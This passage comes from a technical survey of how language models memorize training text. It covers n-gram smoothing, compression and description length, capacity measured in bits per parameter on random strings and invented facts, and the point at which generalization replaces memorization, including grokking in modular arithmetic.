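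The other obstacle is storage, since a text of T tokens contains on the order of T² different contexts. Most of these lie on chains in which each context has only one longer version. A property of Pitman-Yor processes lets the program delete the intermediate contexts in each chain and multiply their discounts together, which leaves at most 2T contexts. The product of the discounts corresponds to D^L in the copying formula, but with a separate D for each length.

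On four million words from the *New York Times*, the sequence memoizer predicted better than Pitman-Yor models of every fixed order tested, and it needed less memory than those with more than four words of context. On the news text Teh had used, its perplexity was 96.9, compared with 101.9 for a Pitman-Yor 4-gram model. It also compressed a standard set of files to 1.89 bits per byte, compared with 2.61 for the common program gzip.

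With unlimited order, the chance of copying a whole passage stays above a fixed level however long the passage is. Suppose again that D is 0.75 at every length and that contexts are unique from three tokens. Given three tokens of a passage, the model continues it correctly with probability 0.25. If it does, the matching context is four tokens long and the next probability is 0.44, then 0.58, and so on towards 1. The product of these probabilities settles at about 0.016, so roughly one attempt in 64 copies the passage to its end. A 20-gram model's chance of leaving the passage never falls below 0.75% per token, and its copies last about 133 tokens on average. The sequence memoizer learns its discounts from the data, and discounts nearer to 1 would make complete copies much rarer.

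A model's order and the length of its training text determine where copying becomes possible, but how the model treats rare events determines how often it happens. Three order-19 models trained on the same text would produce the 50-token passage with probability 1 using raw counts, 0.69 using Kneser-Ney smoothing, and about 10⁻¹⁸ using Katz back-off. Context length alone should therefore be a poor guide to how much a model copies.

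### Noise as smoothing in neural networks

All the methods so far shorten a context by dropping its earliest token, which wastes information. Goodman gives the example of a model that has seen "Show Stan a good time" and must continue "Show John a good". It drops "Show" and then "John", leaving "a good", which could precede almost anything. Grouping similar words into classes improves prediction by about 0.2 bits per word with little training data and about 0.1 with a lot. *Language Modeling with Power Low Rank Ensembles* (Parikh, Dyer and colleagues, 2013) adds levels between one n-gram length and the next by using simplified versions of the count tables, in which words with similar neighbours share statistics. Kneser-Ney is a special case of this method, and the general version predicts better.

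A neural network shares information between similar contexts without anyone defining the classes. Chelba and colleagues trained an LSTM, a network that processes tokens one at a time, but let it use only the last n − 1 tokens. Its perplexity fell from 106 with 5-grams to 93 with 9-grams and 90 with 13-grams, while Kneser-Ney stayed at 143. Longer contexts kept helping once the model could use what it had learned from similar contexts when the exact one was new.

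A network has no counts to discount, however, and it can still overfit. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Data Noising as Smoothing in Neural Network Language Models*, found that altering the training text has a similar effect. With probability γ, they replace each word in the context with a word drawn at random according to its frequency in the corpus. For word pairs, the expected counts in the altered text give

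P_γ(w | u) = (1 − γ) × P(w | u) + γ × P(w)

which is interpolation with a shorter context. Replacing words with a blank placeholder also amounts to interpolation, over every subset of the context words, if the predictions are averaged over many random alterations.

The team then copied the better smoothing methods. They replaced each word with a probability proportional to the number of different words that follow it, divided by how often the word occurs, so words that occur once are the most likely to change. For the Kneser-Ney version, they drew replacements in proportion to the number of different words that precede them and also altered the word to be predicted. On the Penn Treebank, this lowered the perplexity of a large LSTM from 77.5 to 73.4. On a corpus of 15 million words, perplexity fell from 123.6 to 110.6, but replacing words with blanks gave 110.7, so nearly all of the benefit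 there came from adding noise of any kind.

In *Variational Smoothing in Recurrent Neural Network Language Models*, Kong, Melis and colleagues (2019) interpret the noise as uncertainty about the network's parameters. The network represents each word as a list of numbers, so replacing a word amounts to swapping its list for another word's. For prediction, they therefore represent each word by a weighted average of its own list and all the others, whereas Xie and colleagues use the unaltered text. This change improved predictions on two standard datasets.

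Better perplexity doesn't show that noise reduces copying, and there is reason to doubt that it does for long passages. At γ = 0.2, a 35-token stretch keeps about 28 of its original words, more than enough to identify the passage. A large enough network could learn to continue the passage from its noised versions, and it would then easily continue the intact one. The interpolation formula for word pairs doesn't remove this doubt, because it describes a model that sees only one word of context, and a single word seldom identifies a passage.

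## Compression: how much training text a model of a given size can store

A neural network has a fixed number of parameters, so unlike a counting model, it cannot store most of a large corpus. Compression theory offers a way to work out how much it can store, because any program that predicts text can also compress it, and the size of the compressed text measures how much information about the text the program lacked.

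### Predicting and compressing are the same task

Arithmetic coding uses a model's predictions to compress text. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual next token, divides that part in the same way for the token after it, and continues to the end of the text. Then it stores a binary number inside the final interval. A decoder with the same model repeats the divisions and recovers each token by finding which part contains the number.

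For example, an order-1 model of ABRACADABRA gives B a probability of 0.5 after A, and C and D 0.25 each. Every other letter has only one successor. If the decoder already has the first letter and the length of the text, only the four letters that follow an A narrow the interval.

| Letter after A | Probability | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.375 |
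| D | 0.25 | 0.34375 to 0.375 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.34375 to 0.359375 |

Every number whose binary expansion begins 0.010110 lies in the last interval, so the coder outputs 010110. These six bits encode ten letters, which would take 30 bits at three bits per letter.

The width of the final interval is the product of the probabilities, here 1/64, and −log₂(1/64) is 6. For any text, the ideal code length is −log₂ of the probability the model gives it, and an arithmetic coder comes within two bits of that for the whole text. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers already train language models to minimize this quantity, so the training objective is to compress the training data as far as possible. Conversely, a compressor that shortens a text to L bits in effect gives it a probability of 2^(−L). The team used the file compressor gzip in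 this way to continue half-finished images, though the results were noisy.

Under plain sampling, a passage with a code length of L bits appears about once in 2^L attempts.

### Charging for the model

The six bits above leave out the table of probabilities, which the decoder also needs. Kolmogorov complexity includes everything needed to reproduce the data, because it is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the data and then stops.

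In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald uses three strings of 10,000 bits to show how regularity makes data compressible. The first repeats 0001 throughout, and a program of about 43 characters, or 350 bits, can print it. The second comes from tossing a fair coin, and the shortest program that prints it almost certainly has to contain the whole string. The third is random but has four times as many zeros as ones, so it can be described in about 7,200 bits. The choice of programming language matters little for long data, since the shortest programs in two general-purpose languages differ in length by at most a fixed number of bits. The larger obstacle to measuring compressibility this way is that no program can find the shortest program for every string.

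The minimum description length principle replaces arbitrary programs with a limited set of hypotheses that a computer can search. It chooses the hypothesis H that minimizes the total length of a two-part code for the data D:

L(H) + L(D | H)

The length of a two-part description is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis plus the number needed to describe the data with its help. If the data are points on a graph, a straight line takes few bits to describe but leaves large errors to list. A polynomial that passes through every point leaves no errors but needs as many coefficients as there are points. The hypothesis with the shortest total usually lies between these extremes.

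For a hypothesis that gives probabilities, L(D | H) is the code length of the data. L(H) is harder to define, because the same hypothesis can be long in one notation and short in another. For a neural network, the obvious choice is the size of its file. In tests by Delétang and colleagues, Llama 2 7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, compressed a gigabyte of English Wikipedia to 8.9% of its original size, compared with 32.3% for gzip, but the total rose to 1,408.9% when the model's parameters were included at two bytes each. A transformer with only 3.2 million parameters, trained on a tenth of the same file, reached 17.7% with its parameters included. The best model size rises with the amount of data, and for trillions of tokens even billions of parameters are a small part of the total code length.

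### When storing a passage pays

Under the two-part code, storing a passage shortens the total length only if the passage occurs more than once. Suppose a passage takes 100 bits to encode using only the model's general knowledge of language. Storing it adds about 100 bits to the model, plus a few for recognizing where the passage begins, and removes nearly 100 bits from the data at each occurrence. If the passage occurs once, storing it saves nothing, because the bits only move from the data to the model. Storing it saves almost 100 bits if it occurs twice and almost 99,900 if it occurs a thousand times.

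Storing a rule saves space when many different items use it. The 31 digits of 2¹⁰⁰ take about 103 bits to store. If a procedure for multiplying takes 5,000 bits (an invented figure), storing up to 48 answers of that length separately takes less space than storing the procedure, and storing 49 or more takes more. The procedure also solves multiplication problems that never appeared in the data.

In practice, developers fix the network's size before training, so training shortens only the data part of the two-part total. Until the network reaches capacity, it can store more bits without penalty, so storing even a passage that occurs once lowers the training loss. Passages and rules compete for space only when capacity runs short, and the best use of each bit of capacity is then whatever saves the most bits of data.

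Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, describe this competition with the Kolmogorov structure function, which gives the shortest code length that any model up to a given size can achieve for the data. They argue that as the permitted size grows, the best model first captures syntax, which every sentence uses, then common facts, then rarer facts, and finally random details of wording. They trained models of different sizes on facts about people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. Each small model failed on facts below a certain frequency, and larger models learned rarer ones. But the structure function describes the best possible model, which training may not find.

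### Measuring what a model has stored of one passage

The two-part code applies to a whole dataset. To measure a single passage, Morris and colleagues compare the trained model with a reference model, which stands for general knowledge of the kind of data. Their unintended memorization of a passage x is

L(x | reference) − L(x | reference and trained model)

where L is the length of the shortest description. It is the number of bits that the trained model saves someone who already has the reference.

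Nobody can compute shortest descriptions, so the team estimates both terms from probabilities. The first term is the passage's code length under the reference model. The second is its code length under whichever model, reference or trained, gives it the higher probability. The result is the first minus the second, which is zero unless the trained model predicts the passage better.

Suppose a trained model gives each token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.9, for a total code length of 7.6 bits. If the reference gives each token a probability of 0.25, its code length is 100 bits, so the trained model has memorized 92.4 bits of the passage. This result would be very different with other references.

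| Reference | Probability per token | Code length (bits) | Unintended memorization (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak general model | 0.0625 | 200 | 192 |
| Good general model | 0.25 | 100 | 92 |
| Model with expert knowledge of the subject | 0.5 | 50 | 42 |
| Model that has memorized the passage | 0.95 | 4 | 0 |

The figure is too high if the reference model is weak, because the trained model's better grammar and wider knowledge then count as memorization, and too low if the reference model has also stored the passage. Random data avoids both problems because the researchers generate it and know the exact probability of every string.

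For real text, they used two kinds of reference model, both trained on a much larger collection that included the trained model's data. One had the same number of parameters as the trained model. The other, which they call the oracle, was whichever model predicted the text best, and it could be much larger. Using a reference that has seen the passage can undercount memorization, but a model trained on a huge collection has little capacity for any one passage. The risk is greatest for famous or often repeated passages, such as the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, which a good reference has probably memorized too.

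A cleaner reference would be a copy of the same model trained without the passage, but training one for every passage would take a lot of compute. The ideal reference is the true process that generated the data. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) uses it in its proofs, but nobody knows that process for human writing. Any memorization figure for real text therefore depends on the reference used, and it is most reliable when several reasonable references give similar answers.

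The definition also implies that if the passages are independent of one another apart from the process that generated them, the bits memorized from each add up to no more than the information in the model. A model at this limit can store more of some passages only by storing less of others.

### How little of the corpus fits

At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text has these totals:

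- Capacity is 8 billion × 3.6 bits, or 28.8 billion bits, which is 3.6 gigabytes.
- Spread evenly over the training text, that is about 0.002 bits per token.
- At 100 bits per 50-token passage, it is enough for 288 million passages, or 14.4 billion tokens. That is about 0.1% of the corpus.

The 0.1% estimate is high in one respect, because it assumes the model uses none of its capacity for grammar, facts or skills. The share also depends on how many bits each passage takes. Boilerplate that general patterns nearly predict might take only 25 bits per passage, which would raise the share to 0.4%. But even if each parameter held 32 bits of text, the most the model's file can record for each one, the model could store less than 1% of the corpus at 100 bits per passage.

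Memorization spread evenly over the training text would also be useless for recitation. Each 50-token passage would get about 0.1 bits, which raises its probability by about 7%, so a passage with one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of appearing would still almost never appear. Since released models do recite some passages word for word, their memorization must be concentrated on a small part of the training text.

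### Why accurate learning may require storing rare examples

Repeated passages are obvious candidates for storage, because one stored copy saves bits at every occurrence. The argument for storing rare material comes from learning theory. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) set out to explain why neural networks fit the labels of unusual and even mislabelled training examples, which textbooks treat as overfitting. Feldman defines an algorithm as memorizing an example's label if it predicts the label when the example is in the training data and probably would not otherwise.

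The argument assumes that the data come from many subpopulations, such as different species of bird photographed in different settings, and that all members of a subpopulation share a label. The algorithm starts with general information about how subpopulations vary in frequency, but none about any particular one. It cannot predict a subpopulation's label before training on an example, but fitting one example makes it accurate on the rest of that subpopulation.

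In a training set of n examples, some subpopulations appear exactly once. A few of these have a true frequency near 1/n, so they will probably appear again, and their labels are worth storing. Others are so rare that they will almost never recur. An algorithm can't tell the two kinds apart from a single example, so if it ignores the useless examples, it also has to ignore some useful ones.

Feldman proves that the average error of any algorithm is at least the lowest achievable error plus τ₁ times the expected number of once-seen examples it gets wrong, where

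τ₁ = E[α² (1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α (1 − α)^(n−1)]

Here α is the frequency of a subpopulation, and E is the average over the possible frequencies. The ratio is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared once in n examples. With 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law (the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i), τ₁ is about 0.47/n. A subpopulation seen once will therefore appear about 0.47 times, on average, in the next 50,000 examples. Church and Gale measured the same quantity for word pairs in newswire and got 0.448.

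In this case, about 17% of the examples are the only ones of their kind. Failing to fit them adds about 7 percentage points to the error in a ten-class problem where the best achievable error is about 15%. This increase depends on some subpopulations having frequencies near 1/n. If every subpopulation is either common or extremely rare, failing to fit these examples adds almost no error.

This result does not contradict the two-part code, under which storing a passage that occurs once saves no space. The two-part code measures only the data already collected, whereas Feldman's theory concerns errors on future data, where something seen once may well come up again. Later experiments on image collections by Feldman and Zhang support the theory: removing memorized examples from the training data made the models significantly less accurate.

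Storing a label, however, takes only a few bits, which is very different from storing a passage. Brown and colleagues extend the argument to entire examples with a task modelled on next-word prediction. Each of many sources has its own random string of d bits. A training example gives a source's name and the start of its string, cut off at a random point. At test time, the model receives a source's name and the start of its string, cut off at another random point, and must predict the next bit.

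An algorithm that has seen one example from a source can't tell which bit the test will ask for, so it has to keep them all. In the noise-free version, an algorithm whose error is within ε of the best possible must retain at least

(d + 1)/2 × (1 − h(2ε)) bits

where (d + 1)/2 is the average length of the example and h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. For an error within one percentage point of the best, that is about 86% of the example.

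In another of their tasks, most of the stored bits are useless. Each group of examples shares fixed values at a few of d positions, and the rest are random. An algorithm can't tell from one example which positions are fixed, so it has to store most of the random ones too. Any algorithm close to the best possible accuracy must store a constant fraction of all the training data.

These theorems rest on strong assumptions. Brown and colleagues treat the subpopulations as independent, which they call a significant simplification for natural language, though they expect weaker versions of the results to hold without it. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) calls it unclear whether such results extend to more typical datasets. The theorems also don't show that anyone can extract what a model contains. But in experiments on small classifiers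 trained on artificial data, simple attacks recovered, on average, over 97% of the bits of examples seen once in training.

Accurate learning also requires less memorization as the number of examples grows. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) studies groups whose examples scatter around a centre in d dimensions. With n examples of a group, an accurate algorithm has to store about d/n bits of information about them beyond what it learns about the group. For the fixed-position task, the requirement falls much faster, to about d/4ⁿ bits. With more examples, the algorithm can average out their random features and keep only the features that matter.

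These theorems don't limit the size of the model. A constant fraction of 15 trillion tokens is far more than 3.6 gigabytes can hold, so if language resembles these tasks, an 8-billion-parameter model can't come close to the best possible accuracy on rare material. The theorems explain why storing some of it is useful, but don't predict how much a model with limited capacity will store.

### Two predictions

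Memorization should fall once the training data exceed the model's capacity. The average number of bits stored per passage can't exceed capacity divided by the number of passages, so doubling the data halves that limit. With random data, the total number of memorized bits should stay at capacity, because there are no rules to learn. With real text, the total should fall too, because rules should gradually displace stored passages. A rule saves more bits each time it applies to new data, while storing a passage that occurs once never saves more than the number of bits needed to encode it.

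The second prediction is that the remaining memorization will be of repeated or rare items. The case for repeated items is stronger, because storing a passage that occurs a hundred times saves about a hundred times as many bits as storing one of the same length that occurs once. Under the two-part code alone, storing an unusual passage that occurs once is no better than storing an ordinary one, because each saves about one bit for every bit stored. But general patterns help least with unusual text, so storing it helps the model more, and under the long-tail theorems it may also be useful again later.

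Removing repeated passages from the training data separates the two explanations. If the second prediction is right, the text a model still recites after careful deduplication should be mostly unusual.

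## Experiments on random data: measuring capacity

Compression theory predicts how a model should use limited capacity, but not how large that capacity is. Researchers measure it by training models on random strings. These have no grammar, facts or rules, and knowing one string doesn't help predict another. A model that predicts a training string better than chance must therefore have stored something about that string.

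With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, each random token takes 11 bits to encode, so a 64-token sequence takes 704 bits. If a trained model gives a sequence a code length of 204 bits, its unintended memorization of that sequence is 500 bits. The researchers add up this memorization over all training sequences, then repeat the experiment with larger training sets. The total rises while the model has room and then levels off. The highest total is the measured capacity.

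Morris and colleagues did this with GPT-2-style models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters and 64-token sequences. The plateau rose in proportion to model size, at about 3.5 bits per parameter for models with 16-bit parameters and 3.8 for models with 32-bit ones, so doubling the precision added less than 10%. The 2026 conference version of the study, *How much can language models memorize?*, still gives an overall figure of about 3.6. At 3.5 bits, a model with a million parameters can hold the equivalent of about 5,000 complete sequences.

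Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the measurement on a model with 2.2 million parameters. The model stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 training steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. It saved less than a quarter of a bit per sequence on 1,024 random sequences that were not in its training data, so the stored bits were specific to the training data.

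### Estimates from other designs

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured capacity with facts instead of strings. They generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people, each with a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. These attributes plus gender carry about 47.6 bits per person, and the name adds more. The wording varied between copies, and only the names and attributes counted towards capacity. Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

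Song and Ye, in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, used a smaller task. Each example had four random input tokens and one random label from a vocabulary of 115, so a model had to store about 6.8 bits per example. The models they used to measure capacity had about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters and stored 0.785 bits per parameter.

Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained models on 100,000 random strings of 100 bits each. String frequencies followed Zipf's law, so the most common string appeared 100,000 times as often as the rarest. They counted a string as memorized when the model predicted 90% of its bits correctly. Even perfect memorization would not score much higher, because a model must see enough of a string to identify it before it can predict the rest. One-layer models memorized about 0.5 bits per parameter, and twelve-layer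 models memorized about 1 bit per parameter.

### A capacity that seems to grow exponentially

*How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, October 2026) appears to contradict the finding that capacity grows in proportion to model size. The team trained one-layer transformers on random facts of the form (Paris, capital of, France). Every entity had its own token and took part in three relations. For each dataset, the team looked for the smallest width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token) at which the model recalled every fact.

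The number of facts rose more than a thousandfold, from 45 to 49,920, while the smallest width rose only from about 3 to 19. The formula d ≈ 2.76 × ln(N + 81) − 10.1, where d is the width and N the number of facts, fits well, and a statistical test rejected a straight line and a power law. Doubling a large dataset therefore adds about two to the width, so the number of facts a model can hold grows exponentially with its width.

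The explanation is the embedding table, which holds one row of d numbers for every token. In the largest experiment, the facts took about 700,000 bits, but the model had only 4,617 weights outside the table. Storing the facts there would take 152 bits per weight, more than a 32-bit number can hold. Most of the facts must therefore be in the table, which had 99% of the parameters and gained a row with every new entity. When Basareh and colleagues counted all parameters, capacity was between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter for every dataset of 1,560 facts or more.

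The number of bits needed to name an entity grows with the logarithm of the number of entities, so in this design each entity's row must lengthen at the same rate to keep the bits per parameter constant. With 16,640 entities, naming one takes about 14 bits, so the three facts about an entity take about 42 bits. Its row has 19 numbers, which makes about 2.2 bits per number.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, prove that a network of this kind can work. In their construction, an entity's row combines the answers to every question about it, and a small feed-forward layer picks out the relevant one. The width grows with the logarithm of the number of entities, but the total parameter count is similar to that of earlier constructions. They also froze a trained feed-forward layer and rebuilt the entity rows for a new set of facts. The network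 then answered correctly without further training.

Basareh and colleagues kept the number of facts at 9,216 and reduced the number of entities. As the table shrank, the model had to be wider. With 9,216 entities and one relation, a width of 6 was enough. With 144 entities and 64 relations, the model needed a width of 46. By the paper's formula for counting parameters, these models held about 2.2 and 1.8 bits per parameter, respectively. Adding layers gave a similar result. At width 8, one layer held 730 facts and sixteen layers held 4,850, far fewer than sixteen times as many. Both models still held about 2 bits per parameter when the table is included.

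The finding is therefore compatible with linear capacity. It is also hard to apply to released models, which have a fixed vocabulary and can't add a row for every new person or place. Basareh and colleagues note that they did not test whether the logarithmic rule holds when the table's size is fixed.

### Why the figures differ

| Study | What the model had to store | How the researchers counted | Training | Bits per parameter |
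|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random 64-token sequences | All bits saved, including partial storage | 1 million steps | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random 64-token sequences | The same | 256,000 steps | 3.95 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts | Perfect recall of every fact | Up to 40,000 exposures per fact | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | Bits in names and attributes | 1,000 exposures per fact | 2 |
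| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | Bits in names and attributes | 100 exposures per fact | 1 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random 100-bit strings | Strings with 90% accuracy | 80,000 or 200,000 steps | 0.5 to 1 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | Bits saved on labels | Up to 5,000 passes, with weight decay and dropout | 0.785 |

Measured capacity can differ by a factor of two depending on whether researchers require perfect recall or also count partial recall. Tan and colleagues trained a 550,000-parameter adapter, a small set of weights added to a frozen model. It stored 98% of the bits in 800 sequences, 93% in 1,600 and 54% in 3,200. The last figure is equivalent to 1,728 complete sequences, over twice what the adapter held when its recall was nearly perfect.

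Training conditions also affect measured capacity. Song and Ye used weight decay, which pushes parameters towards zero, and dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training. Both make it harder to store arbitrary details. In the Zipf experiment, the twelve-layer models saw the rarest strings only about 42 times each, fewer than in Allen-Zhu and Li's 100-exposure test. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, as earlier studies had, the width needed grew roughly as the three-quarter power of the number of facts, and the logarithmic pattern disappeared.

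The training setup can make a model's measured capacity too low. Tan and colleagues attached an adapter to a frozen network with random weights, and it stored only 0.71 bits per adapter parameter. The frozen network's output scores were so small that the softmax could not give any token a probability above about 2%. When they added a single trainable number that multiplied the scores, the same adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter.

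All of these estimates are therefore lower bounds. A training run that stores 3.95 bits per parameter shows that the network can hold that much, but a run that stores less may have stopped too early or used the wrong settings. The upper limit is the number of bits in the parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding trained parameters to 8 bits barely reduced capacity, while rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Kajitsuka and Sato, whom Basareh and colleagues cite, proved that roughly √N parameters are enough to memorize N facts. But if the answers are random, each parameter has to store about √N bits, or a thousand bits for a million facts, which is impossible at ordinary precision.

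### How quickly models memorize

A model's speed at memorizing depends on how full it is. Song and Ye define the capacity fraction f as the number of bits in the dataset divided by the model's estimated capacity. Across ten dataset sizes and 44 model widths, the number of passes through the data that a model needed to reach 99% accuracy on random labels fell roughly on one curve:

T ≈ 12.07 × exp(11.11 f)

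This gives 37 passes at a tenth of capacity, 194 at a quarter, and about 3,100 at half. Doubling the number of parameters halves f, so a larger model memorizes the same data in far fewer passes. Basareh and colleagues saw the same steep rise in training time as they reduced the width toward the smallest that worked.

The curve was fitted to measurements between 2% and 51% of capacity, and its constants are imprecise. A separate fit to part of that range gives 2.94 × exp(15.5 f). Song and Ye excluded 1,076 of 4,400 runs that had not reached 99% accuracy within 5,000 passes, so the curve probably understates the time for models near capacity. They also measured accuracy with dropout on, and the same models appeared to memorize two to fourteen times faster when it was turned off.

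Nguyen and colleagues found a different reason why larger models memorize faster. In their Zipf experiment, models memorized rarer strings after fewer presentations. A string ten times as rare needed about a fifth as many presentations in twelve-layer models and about a seventh as many in one-layer models. The models memorized the common strings first, so they had more training in memorization by the time they memorized the rare ones. The trend had the same slope in models of all sizes but continued to rarer strings in larger models.

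To test whether practice was the cause, the team replaced all the strings with new random ones after 40,000 training steps. Accuracy immediately fell to chance, but it recovered much faster than it had risen the first time. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorized some of the new strings after training on them once. The capacity fraction can't explain the faster learning, because the network and the dataset were the same size as before. By the end of the second phase, the models had forgotten the original strings.

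### Attention and feed-forward layers

The model must be carrying over a method of memorizing from one set of random strings to the next, and Nguyen and colleagues looked for this method in the two main parts of a transformer. Attention layers bring information from earlier tokens to the current position, and feed-forward layers then process each position separately.

The team combined the attention layer from the end of the second phase with the feed-forward layers saved at the end of the first. This hybrid predicted the original strings better than chance, although the complete second-phase model had forgotten them. The feed-forward layers must therefore have stored at least some information specific to those strings. The attention layer had learned something more general. A simple classifier using its output could identify which of 1,000 new strings the model was reading with more than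 80% accuracy, even early in training. The classifier's accuracy stayed well below 50% when it used the output of the feed-forward layers.

Their explanation is that attention learns to produce a compact label for any string, and the feed-forward layers use that label to look up the string's next bit. Learning to make good labels takes time, but the same method then works for every new string. Larger models have more attention heads (units that each select which earlier positions to read), so they can pass on more detailed labels.

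Other experiments partly support this division of labour. In the 2.2-million-parameter model, Tan and colleagues' adapters on feed-forward layers stored 3.06 bits per parameter, compared with 2.03 for similarly sized adapters on attention layers. But when Allen-Zhu and Li removed the feed-forward layers, capacity stayed near 2 bits per parameter with 1,000 exposures, though it fell by a factor of more than 1.5 with 100. Ravfogel and colleagues' network kept its facts in the embedding table and used the feed-forward layer only to select among them. Training probably stores data in feed-forward layers because they are easiest to write to, and in other parts of the network when training runs long enough or there is no alternative.

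### What random strings leave out

In random data with 11 bits per token, two or three tokens are usually enough to identify one sequence among a million, while a typical context in a large collection of English becomes unique only after about ten. These experiments are therefore a poor guide to how long a prompt must be before a model recites real text.

They also repeat the data far more often than ordinary training does. Most passages in a web-scale corpus appear once or a few times, while the capacity estimates above all come from models that saw their data more often. The single-presentation result shows that a practised model can store something it has seen once, but only for some strings in one small network. A model trained on language also does worse on random tokens at first. Before Tan and colleagues trained their adapters, a model trained on Wikipedia text needed 1,165 bits to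 encode a 704-bit sequence, because it assigned higher probability to tokens that form sentences.

We also can't infer from a model's capacity how much it stores when its training has another purpose. Tan and colleagues trained the same adapter on addition problems by supervised fine-tuning, which shows the model correct answers, and by reinforcement learning, which only scores the model's own attempts. At equal accuracy, the supervised adapter stored about three times as much information specific to its training examples as the one trained by reinforcement learning.

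The largest limitation of these experiments is that random strings give a model nothing to learn besides the strings themselves. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that structured knowledge takes up so much of a real model that the room for random facts is orders of magnitude smaller than the parameter count suggests. That argument is theoretical, but Allen-Zhu and Li saw strong competition for capacity in an experiment. When seven out of every eight training tokens came from useless text, the capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Starting each useful passage with a special token reduced the drop to a factor of 2, since the model could then distinguish useful text from useless text. Nguyen and colleagues suggest training on strings with a controlled amount of structure, such as the output of Markov chains, to test whether practice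 still speeds up memorization when there are also rules to learn.

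## Experiments on text, arithmetic and images: when generalization replaces memorization

Compression theory predicts that, for real text but not for random strings, memorization will fall once the training data exceed a model's capacity, as general patterns replace stored passages. Morris and colleagues tested this by repeating their random-string experiment on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. They trained models of different sizes on growing numbers of 64-token sequences. FineWeb's developers had already removed duplicates, but cutting the text to 64 tokens left 1 to 2% of the sequences as duplicates, which the team also removed.

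Memorization, measured against the oracle (the reference model that predicted the text best), rose at first, as it had with random strings, but then fell instead of levelling off. Part of the fall comes from how memorization was measured. A small model is worse than the oracle at predicting language in general, so it could retain a few bits about a sequence and still score zero because it predicted that sequence worse than the oracle did.

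The loss on unseen text rose as the training set approached the model's capacity, then fell quickly once the training set exceeded it. Researchers call this pattern double descent, because the error typically falls, rises to a peak and falls again. The second fall began at roughly 100,000 sequences, depending on model size, when the size of the data in bits was about equal to the model's capacity. As a rough check, a model with 7 million parameters can hold about 25 million bits at 3.6 bits per parameter. That is enough for 100,000 sequences of 250 bits each, or about 4 bits per token.

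Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can't store every sequence separately has to share information between sequences, and that this sharing produces generalization. But they also found double descent with random bit strings, which have no patterns in common. In that case, test loss probably fell again only because the model had stored less about each string and so made fewer confident wrong guesses about new ones. A fall in test loss just after the data exceeds the model's capacity is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned rules.

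To test extraction, the team gave each model the first 32 tokens of a sequence and checked whether greedy decoding produced the rest. With very small training sets, the models completed every training sequence. The rate fell as the training set grew, but it settled above zero, at almost exactly the rate for 10,000 sequences the models had not seen. With enough deduplicated data, then, successful extraction came from general predictability, and being in the training set gave a sequence no measurable advantage. The result depends on the deduplication, and an average rate could hide a few sequences that a model did store.

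### Competing speeds in arithmetic

Morris and colleagues use "grokking" for what happens once a model's capacity is full. The term usually refers to a delay during training, in which a model reaches nearly perfect accuracy on its training data long before its accuracy on unseen data catches up. If capacity alone explained this delay, it should appear in any model with enough room to memorize its training set.

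Song and Ye tested this in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* with modular division, in which numbers wrap around at a prime p like hours on a clock. The answer to a/b is the number that gives a when multiplied by b. Modulo 7, for example, 3/5 is 2, because 5 × 2 is 10, which wraps around to 3. They trained small transformers on a random half of all the problems for a given prime and tested them on the other half. For p = 113, a model could fit the 6,328 training problems by storing their answers, which takes about 43,000 bits, or by learning to divide.

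For several primes, the smallest models that mastered the task had slightly too little capacity to store all the answers, so they must have found a more compact solution. Somewhat larger models had ample capacity to memorize the answers, but they too generalized without delay. Only still larger models grokked consistently, meaning that generalization was delayed in all ten training runs at a given size.

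Song and Ye explain this as a race between generalization and memorization. They measured how many passes through the data a model needed to learn division, then how many the same model needed to memorize random labels with the same number of bits. Both times fall as models grow. Generalization time falls roughly in inverse proportion to model size, while memorization time depends exponentially on the capacity fraction and falls more steeply. Their fitted formulas give these figures for p = 113.

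| Parameters | Capacity relative to the data | Passes to memorize | Passes to generalize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120,000 | 2.2 times | 3,700 | 220 |
| 200,000 | 3.6 times | 210 | 120 |
| 300,000 | 5.4 times | 51 | 79 |

The two times cross at about 245,000 parameters, where the model has more than four times the capacity it needs to memorize the answers. Across ten primes, the measured crossing point correlated almost perfectly with the model size at which grokking began (a rank correlation of 0.988), and it predicted that size better than capacity alone. But it consistently overestimated the size, which was typically about 32% below the crossing point.

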